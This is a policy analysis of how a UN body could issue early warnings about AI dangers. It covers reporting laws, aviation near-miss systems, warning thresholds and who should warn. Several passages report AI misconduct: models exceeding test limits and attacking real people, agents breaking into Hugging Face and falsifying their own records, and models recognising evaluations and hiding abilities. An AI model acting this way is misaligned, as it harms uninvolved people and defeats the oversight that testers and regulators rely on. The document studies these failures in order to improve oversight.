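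Once people are using a model, the company that runs it can search its logs for signs of misuse, such as one customer asking for help with many parts of the same cyberattack. Searching logs raises privacy concerns, and it works only while the model stays on the company's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it privately and nobody has a full set of logs. Özcan and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice recognises this difficulty and relies more on safeguards before release.

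Testers can also have near misses to report. In July 2026 the UK institute discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real, uninvolved people. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default. Other laboratories running similar tests could learn from this incident.

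Whistleblowers can expose dangers that a company has recognised but kept to itself, which every other source misses. But an employee may have seen only part of the evidence or may have a grievance, so the mechanism would need a way to check claims without revealing who made them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

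### When a model suspects a test

Testers assume that a model will behave in much the same way after a test as during it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines this assumption because the model might hide a dangerous ability during the test or avoid behaviour that it would show elsewhere.

Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that the UK institute published on 2 December. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

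A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings for signs that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate nobody knows how far to discount a good test result.

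A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated. When the UK institute recreated its July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

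Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An early-warning mechanism that received only the scores could not determine which explanation was correct.

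If tests before release become less reliable, other evidence has to make up for it. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes two further forms of oversight: monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers increasingly monitor models by using one AI system to check the actions and written reasoning of another. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful. A mechanism would need several kinds of evidence about each model, and every test result should come with a note on whether the model appeared to suspect it was being tested.

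### What developers must report

The main legal duties differ in what triggers them and how much time they allow.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model reaches 10^25 operations of training, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
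| EU code of practice | The same, for developers that have signed | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
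| California's SB 53 | A large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | A cybersecurity incident above a set level of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator |
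| China's rules on software flaws | The maker of a product learns of a security flaw in it | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

China's deadlines for cybersecurity incidents are by far the shortest, but both sets of Chinese rules in the table cover cybersecurity in general, so they would not apply if a chatbot helped someone make a poison. China's rules for generative AI services do require providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, but they set no deadline in hours or days.

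Most of these duties take effect too late to provide an early warning. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody but falsified a few of their own records, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the breach qualified.

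The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but its five-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the likely link on 20 July, so even if the code applied to this internal test, a report would have been due around 25 July, after OpenAI had already told the public on 21 July. Neither the code nor SB 53 clearly required a report on the signs that staff had seen in May and June, when a warning could still have helped Hugging Face.

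The regular reporting duties come closest to what an early-warning mechanism needs. A developer must tell the European Commission about a very large model even if nothing has gone wrong, and California receives summaries about models that only the developer's own staff use. But developers write these summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the state no general right to test the models.

### Could any of this go to the UN?

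Present rules would allow very little of the confidential information to go to the UN. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed on how to protect it. The UN is not a national regulator, so this provision does not cover it. Under SB 53, California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The law does not mention foreign governments or international bodies.

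China's 2021 rules on software flaws go further, forbidding people from sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a weakness in software that hospitals around the world use, the laboratory could apparently tell the manufacturer but not the UN.

Summaries are easier to share. From 2027 California must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it receives, and the Panel could use that like any other public source. Developers could also volunteer information, within the limits of export controls and their contracts. AI safety institutes already cooperate in pairs. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together.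 Institutes could make similar agreements with the UN, but each would first have to agree with its developers which results it may share.

### What 24 countries have in place

The report that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference includes the broadest recent comparison of national arrangements. It examined 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

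| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Identifying and continuously monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40 per cent |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30 per cent |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

Many governments, in other words, watch for danger without having a reliable way to collect reports of it or pass them abroad.

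In this desk study, the researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 indicators. For incident reporting, they asked whether a country had an official channel, a legal duty to report and rules that covered near misses. They also looked for evidence that authorities passed reports on and dealt with incidents. Each country received one of five grades per indicator, and the top two counted as relatively stable. Laws and institutions had to be in place by 31 August 2026, while records of enforcement or responses could date from January 2024 onwards.

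Some grading rules affect the result. The researchers gave France, Germany and Italy credit for EU law, and could also count state laws such as California's. General cybersecurity rules did not count unless they mentioned AI, so China's one-hour deadline would presumably have earned it no credit. A "no" meant only that the researchers had found no evidence, which could penalise a government that keeps its procedures secret.

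The sample is not representative of the world. It includes 13 high-income countries but only three from the lower-middle and low-income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers chose countries partly because they published enough information, and they warn against applying the findings elsewhere. The share of countries with stable reporting is probably lower worldwide, since countries that publish little about AI governance are likely to have less of it.

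### How aviation gets people to admit mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew reported the incident to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

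The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report near misses. Few were willing to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report, with a name and contact details on a detachable strip.
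2. Specialists read it and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. They return the strip as proof of the report and remove details that could identify anyone.
4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. The anonymised report goes into a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it discovers a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the person has a clean record for the previous five years. These legal protections give pilots a strong personal reason to report accidental violations, such as straying from an assigned altitude, but no reason to report deliberate ones.

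NASA has received more than two million reports. They are strong evidence that a mistake can happen, but they can't be used to measure how often it does, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. The EU combines this approach with mandatory reporting, requiring aviation workers to report certain events within 72 hours. Employers may not punish them for honest mistakes, but may punish wilful misconduct or gross recklessness.

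In a similar system for AI, reports would need to go to a body that neither regulates developers nor competes with them. It could accept reports from individual engineers as well as companies, which would let it collect signs like those at OpenAI in May 2026 without anyone having to decide that they amounted to an incident. The protection should cover the person who reports but leave the company liable for any harm, so that a developer can't escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it.

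Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Tens of thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, so removing a name and a flight number hides the reporter quite well. There are so few frontier developers that a report of 1,200 agents improvising a message board would identify one company, and perhaps one team. The recipient could delay publication, combine several reports or describe only the weakness they had in common, but this would withhold detail that other developers might need.

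### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some information could do more harm if it spread. Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each learned, from tests of models they had not yet released, that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet has flaws. According to the companies' joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

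The public learned that the weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat, and that the remedy is to switch to "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, what methods they used, or the exact dates of discovery.

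Withholding the methods was surely right. A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw within weeks, but replacing cryptography across banks, hospitals and governments takes years, and a published method would help attackers throughout that time. But secrecy provides only a limited delay. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and anyone with a strong enough model now knows that there is something to find. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they learn how to decrypt them, so a foreign ministry can be only partly reassured by a statement that there is "no immediate threat".

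Other governments had to rely on announcements that were hard to reconcile. On 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). An official in Nairobi or Jakarta could reasonably have wondered which systems to replace first. Because the dates are secret, outsiders cannot work out how long the US government had known. That matters to foreign governments because the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts theirs.

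A UN mechanism could have helped without holding the secret. To warn its members, it would have needed to know which kinds of system were at risk, how urgently to replace them and with what. It would not have needed the method of attack, and it would be safer without it, since a database of such methods would attract every intelligence service in the world. Information could go out at three levels:

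- everyone learns that a danger exists and what to do;
- security officials in each country learn which systems to deal with first;
- only the discoverers and a few reviewers see the method.

The reviewers would be the hardest part to arrange. If nobody outside the United States may examine the evidence, other governments have to take the warning on trust, and a false alarm could make them spend billions replacing secure systems. A small group of cryptographers from several countries could inspect the proof under strict secrecy and confirm only that the danger is real. Governments would have to agree on the group beforehand, and the country that made the discovery would have to show foreigners something its intelligence agencies might prefer to keep secret.

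## When is the evidence strong enough to warn?

A warning is justified when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the precautions it calls for. If the harm would be severe and the precautions are cheap, a warning can be justified even when the danger is unlikely, so a good warning system may raise many false alarms. Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades. The probabilities, costs and losses in the AI examples below are invented for illustration because nobody has reliable figures.

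### Weighing the precaution against the loss

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L, and the chance that the danger is real is p. A government that takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. A government that does nothing loses L if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages p × L. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If delaying a model's release for more tests causes 1 unit of harm, and an attack using the model would cause 50, the threshold for delaying is a 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent, chance of an attack. At a 3 per cent chance, doing nothing would cause 1.5 units of harm on average, compared with 1 unit from the delay.

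*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $60 in total at $10 an hour, while a wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though as many as nine in ten of his warnings might then be false.

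L includes only the loss that the precaution would avert. If a delay prevented only half the damage from an attack, L would fall to 25 and the threshold would rise to 4 per cent. C has to include less visible costs, such as the benefits that a hospital forgoes while it waits for a useful model. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the full loss of 50 would compare a cost of 1 with a loss of 5, and would see no reason to delay if the chance of an attack was below 20 per cent.

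The rule gives little guidance on the most extreme dangers. If L is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify the precaution, so almost any speculation about human extinction would justify almost any precaution, including precautions that conflict with each other. The rule works best when officials can estimate the loss at least roughly and the precaution is cheap and easy to undo.

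### How much one test result proves

Suppose 2 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous ability. This starting estimate is called the prior. A test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged model is dangerous:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.155, or about 16 per cent

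The result is easier to see with 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one test | 18 | 98 | 16 per cent |
| Flagged by two independent tests | About 16 | About 10 | 62 per cent |
| Cleared by one test | 2 | 882 | 0.2 per cent |

Most of the flagged models are safe because safe models far outnumbered dangerous ones to begin with. But 16 per cent are dangerous, which is eight times the 2 per cent threshold, so delaying every flagged model is still right. The delays cost 116 units in total and avert 18 attacks that would together have cost 900.

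| Policy for the 1,000 models | Cost of delays | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delay | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always delay | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Delay after one positive result | 116 | 100 | 216 |
| Delay only after two positive results | 26 | 190 | 216 |

The last two policies tie because of the numbers chosen. One positive and one negative result on this test cancel out, which returns the chance to 2 per cent, exactly the threshold. If an attack would cost 100 instead of 50, the tie disappears, because acting on the first result costs 316 and waiting for the second costs 406. The tie also disappears if an attack could happen while officials wait. The best policy may be to delay the release at once and lift the delay if the second test finds nothing.

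The 62 per cent figure holds only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is often unrealistic. Two laboratories that use the same practice network may both mistake the same harmless behaviour for an attack. In the worst case, the second test repeats the first one's errors and the chance stays at 16 per cent.

### When a model hides what it can do

Suppose some dangerous models recognise the test and perform below their ability, which lowers the detection rate from 90 to 45 per cent. The test then misses 11 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 2, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent.

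That is still below the 2 per cent threshold, so officials could let the model go ahead. But if an attack would cause a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and a clean result no longer justifies skipping the delay. Repeating the same test would help little, because a model that hid its ability once could do so again.

Concealment weakens positive results less than negative ones. A flagged model would have about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous instead of 16, still well above the threshold. An early-warning mechanism should therefore continue to act on positive results even when it no longer relies on negative ones.

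### When nobody knows the starting probability

The prior is the weakest number in the example. Forecasters can count past tornadoes, but nobody has a record of how often new AI models are capable of causing a catastrophe. In its September brief, the Panel found no reliable estimate of the likelihood of a severe loss of control.

| Prior | After one positive result | After two independent positive results |
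|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 16 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 69 per cent | 95 per cent |

Experts with such different priors would disagree about how dangerous a flagged model was, but they might still agree on what to do. If a 2 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify delaying a release, one positive result is sufficient for anyone whose prior is above roughly 0.23 per cent. A sceptic who starts at 0.5 per cent and a pessimist who starts at 20 per cent would therefore both delay. The Panel could state how likely a danger must be to justify a given precaution, and let governments judge whether it is that likely.

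The test's error rates are also uncertain, but testers can partly measure them. For example, they could train a model to hide a harmless skill and see how often the test detects it.

### What a delay costs

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(t ÷ 3.6) over a delay of t months.

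| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 62 days | From OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach to the Panel's brief | 1.5 times |
| 118 days | From the first signs at OpenAI to the brief | 2.1 times |
| 8 months | From the brief to the next Global Dialogue | 4.7 times |
| 12 months | From one annual report to the next | 10 times |

If the leading systems could complete ten-hour tasks on the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, they could complete 15-hour tasks by the time the brief appeared.

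The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put annual growth at between eight and 13 times. There is more doubt about whether the recent pace will last. In January 2026 METR still gave the long-run doubling time as six to seven months, which implies growth of only three to four times a year.

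### What task length does not show about risk

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's "time horizon" as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete 50% of the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours, and usually finishes much faster than a person would.

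The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to a January note for METR (2026). The measure is therefore more relevant to cyberattacks than to biological weapons, which also require laboratory work.

Even within software, a longer horizon on tests may not mean an equally longer horizon in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. Naam mainly criticises people who extrapolate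 the measure, but his comparison suggests that a 62-day delay may matter less than the table implies.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

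Whether a 50% success rate is enough also depends on the user. A bank can't trust its payments to an agent that fails half the time, but a criminal who can try again may find that agent good enough. Trying again helps only with some tasks, though. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

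A tenfold increase in task length does not mean ten times the danger, because the measure doesn't cover whether a model would try to cause harm, who can use it, or how well its targets defend themselves. Risk might jump when models gain one critical ability, or fall if defenders use the same models to repair their software first. The growth factor is most useful for judging how quickly an assessment goes out of date.

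### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to every warning. If people start ignoring warnings after false alarms, a low threshold does harm that the rule leaves out. The best evidence on this is mixed. It comes from the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people where false alarms were more common. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas). They estimate that forecasters could not have saved lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false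 alarms. However, they measured deaths and not behaviour, so they could not confirm that people had ignored the warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, yet they were not aware that their counties had more. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. If people don't notice false alarms, it is hard to see how false alarms change their behaviour, and some other difference between the counties may be partly responsible. The researchers urge significant caution.

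Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such link in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But nearly 90 per cent of warnings in the average respondent's county were false alarms, and for about 30 per cent of respondents, every warning was. With so little variation among these high rates, the surveys may have been unable to detect an effect. They also cite an earlier study in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the weather service, so staying silent to protect one's credibility is also risky.

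People can also tire of warnings about a real danger. A study described in the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) credits the public's response to alerts and the government's communications with preventing up to 45 per cent of casualties in the first months of the war. The alerts became less effective over time.

Roulston and Smith calculated how far a forecaster should raise the threshold if false alarms do make people less likely to respond. Their simplest model assumes that the share of people who respond equals the threshold, and that forecasts of every probability are equally common. If precautions cost very little, the share of the expected loss that warnings avert is then t × (1 − t²), where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10 per cent, warnings avert about a tenth of the loss. The best threshold is about 58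 per cent, where they avert 38 per cent. Britain's weather service used a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for its early warnings at the time.

That result is not a good reason for an AI body to wait until a danger is more likely than not before warning. In the same study, raising the warning threshold cuts average costs by less than 5 per cent when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. An AI alert would also go first to a fairly small group of officials and companies who, unlike households listening for a siren, can read the reasons for it and ask questions. The tornado studies are therefore only a rough guide to how ministries would behave.

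Being honest about uncertainty probably makes warnings more credible. University College London's Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that transparency from agencies can reduce scepticism and build trust. For an AI alert, this would mean giving the estimated chance that the danger is real and, if the alarm proves false, later explaining why.

### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no warning depends on an unstated assumption about what its recipients stand to lose by acting or by waiting. A hospital with old software might want to act at a 2 per cent chance of an attack, while a company that would lose a day's business by disconnecting might wait for 20 per cent. If the alert gives a probability, each can apply its own threshold. Even a range such as 5 to 15 per cent would be enough for both to decide.

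Several alert levels would let the response grow with the evidence. Each step up needs its own threshold, based on the cost it adds and the further loss it would avert. The table divides the earlier loss of 50 among three steps.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Threshold | When the example reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask other developers to check their logs | 0.1 | 10 | 1 per cent | Before any test |
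| Delay release for more tests | 1 | 20 | 5 per cent | After one positive result |
| Stop all use of the model | 10 | 20 | 50 per cent | After two positive results |

A lower warning level makes it easier to warn early because it requires less of everyone. But people may learn to ignore every level except the highest, as donors did in Somalia in 2011. Tying each level to a specific action would make that less likely.

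### Thresholds fixed in advance

Setting the threshold for a warning in advance prevents an argument about it when a warning may be needed. Astronomers issued a notice about the asteroid 2024 YR4 when they put its chance of hitting Earth at 1.3 per cent, because they had agreed on a threshold of 1 per cent years earlier.

AI thresholds would usually have to refer to test results, since nobody can calculate a probability as astronomers do, but test results are imprecise. The METR note put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a rule required action at eight hours, the best estimate would be below the threshold and the top of the range far above it. The rule should therefore specify which figure counts. It makes sense to use the top of the range for a light precaution and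 the best estimate for a burdensome one.

Tests can also become too easy for the models they assess. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A warning system could not have applied a 20-hour threshold until someone wrote harder tasks. Developers might also adjust a model to score just under a published threshold. An AI body could keep some test questions secret and review its thresholds on a fixed schedule, changing them at other times only if it publishes its reasons.

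### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A successful AI warning may remove the danger it describes, which can make it harder to verify than a tornado warning. If a developer repairs a model before anyone misuses it, outsiders see an alarming announcement and then no harm. Taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so forecasters can check afterwards whether one touched down in the area they warned.

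In the example with 1,000 models, officials delay the release of 116, each after one positive result. Suppose every delay works, and the two dangerous models that the test missed are used in attacks. The public record would show 116 warnings, none followed by an attack, and two attacks that the system failed to predict. Critics would call the system useless, although it had prevented 18 attacks.

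A fairer record would count how often testers confirmed the dangerous ability instead of what happened next. After each alert, independent testers could examine the model without time pressure. They would find the ability in 18 of the 116 models, and officials could compare that with the 16 per cent they had predicted. Testers would also need to re-examine a sample of the models that passed, because otherwise nobody would learn until the attacks that two of those models had the ability too.

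## Who should issue a warning, and who should have to act on it?

Scientists can judge that a danger has reached an agreed level, but only governments can force a company to respond, so someone has to alert them. The Panel could do this itself through thematic briefs, advise the Secretary-General, review technical institutes' findings, or leave the decision to governments. Only the briefs clearly fit the present resolution, and so far they have been too slow for a danger that develops within days.

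| Who warns | Speed | Independence | Access to secrets | Does resolution 79/325 allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel, through briefs | Weeks | High | None by right | Yes |
| The Secretary-General, on the Panel's advice | About a day, once the Panel has agreed | Moderate, since the post depends on governments | None by right | The text neither provides for it nor forbids it |
| Technical institutes, with the Panel as reviewer | Days to detect a danger, longer to review it | Moderate, since most institutes belong to governments | The best of the four, if developers cooperate | For published findings, yes; for secret ones, doubtful |
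| Governments, on scientific advice | Hours to months | Low | Good at home, poor abroad | The Global Dialogue can discuss a danger but has no power to issue an alert |

### The Panel and its briefs

The Panel could warn faster than it did in September 2026 without any change to its mandate. The UN General Assembly let it set up working groups as needed and did not say that all 40 members must approve every text. Six members with the right expertise could write a two-page notice within days, and the Co-Chairs could publish it as preliminary. The notice would carry less authority than a text by 40 experts and would be more likely to contain a mistake.

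Confidential information is a bigger problem for the Panel. Its job is to assess existing research, which would hardly include a private message from a worried engineer. The resolution also has no rules for protecting what members hear in confidence, so a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against telling the Panel anything.

### The Secretary-General as the sender

The head of WHO declares health emergencies after hearing from an advisory committee, and the UN Secretary-General could play a similar role for AI. The Assembly's resolution gives him only administrative tasks, such as recommending the Panel's members and arranging its support staff, but it does not stop him from announcing a danger the Panel has identified. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he may also bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace and security.

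Article 99 can put a subject on the Security Council's agenda, but it can't make the Council act. António Guterres invoked it over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. The article also would not suit every AI danger, because it covers only threats to international peace and security. A wave of voice-cloning fraud, for example, could ruin thousands of people without threatening peace.

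A Secretary-General can speak about military AI, which the Panel is not allowed to assess. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that linking AI to nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He would have to seek advice on such dangers elsewhere, perhaps from his own Scientific Advisory Board, which the United Nations describes as separate from the Panel.

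Much would depend on who was Secretary-General. Guterres has pushed the subject hard. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September he asked for a shared understanding of when powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and warned that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem. But he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, and his successor may have other priorities. Any permanent member of the Security Council can also veto a candidate for the post or for a second term, which gives a Secretary-General reason to hesitate before naming an American or Chinese model in an alert. Criteria agreed in advance would offer some protection, since the Secretary-General could claim to be merely applying them.

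### Technical institutes, with the Panel as reviewer

AI safety institutes test some models before release, so they may see a danger weeks before the Panel could read about it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues made the fullest argument for dividing the work among several bodies in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024), which predates the Panel. Drawing on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they argued that no single institution could meet all the demands on it. Including more countries slows the work, while covering more subjects attracts more governments but gives them more to disagree about. A body that insists on peer-reviewed research also cannot use the newest data, which companies keep to themselves.

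They therefore proposed two reports. Governments and scientists would write one together at the UN, over several years, and it would cover benefits as well as risks. Independent academics would write the other at least once a year, and it would cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments would do little more than endorse the second report's questions. The UN could formally request it as an input, but its publication would not depend on the UN's timetable.

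The yearly report would need a permanent host outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues gave three candidates these provisional ratings:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to political and commercial disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a global association of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

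The ratings date from August 2024, when only ten countries and the EU had committed to founding institutes. They also concern a yearly report, whereas for an alert, competence and access to secrets matter more than inclusiveness, at least in the first few days. This strengthens the case for the institutes.

The General Assembly then did almost the reverse of what the paper recommended for the UN by creating a panel of scientists whose findings do not need government approval. Pouget and colleagues had feared that such a body might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They seem to have worried too much about dilution, since the Panel devoted its first brief entirely to loss of control. But the complaints Oweke describes suggest they were right about legitimacy.

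Their most useful idea for an alert system is the "trusted intermediary", a body that receives confidential data from companies and filters, aggregates and anonymises it before scientists see it. Legal reporting duties, or protection from liability for those who report honestly, could encourage companies to take part. An institute in this role could tell the Panel that agents had escaped from a test without naming the developer. The institute would still depend on access, which developers can refuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

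It would matter a great deal whether the first notice went out before or after the Panel's review. Suppose OpenAI had reported to an institute on 5 July 2026, when its staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. If the institute took two days to check the report, the Panel took seven to review it and an official took one more to sign the alert, the alert would have gone out on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A preliminary notice sent right after the institute's check would have gone out on 7 July, four days before the break-in. It could have told companies what to look for, though not which company was the target. The Panel would then confirm or withdraw the notice after its review.

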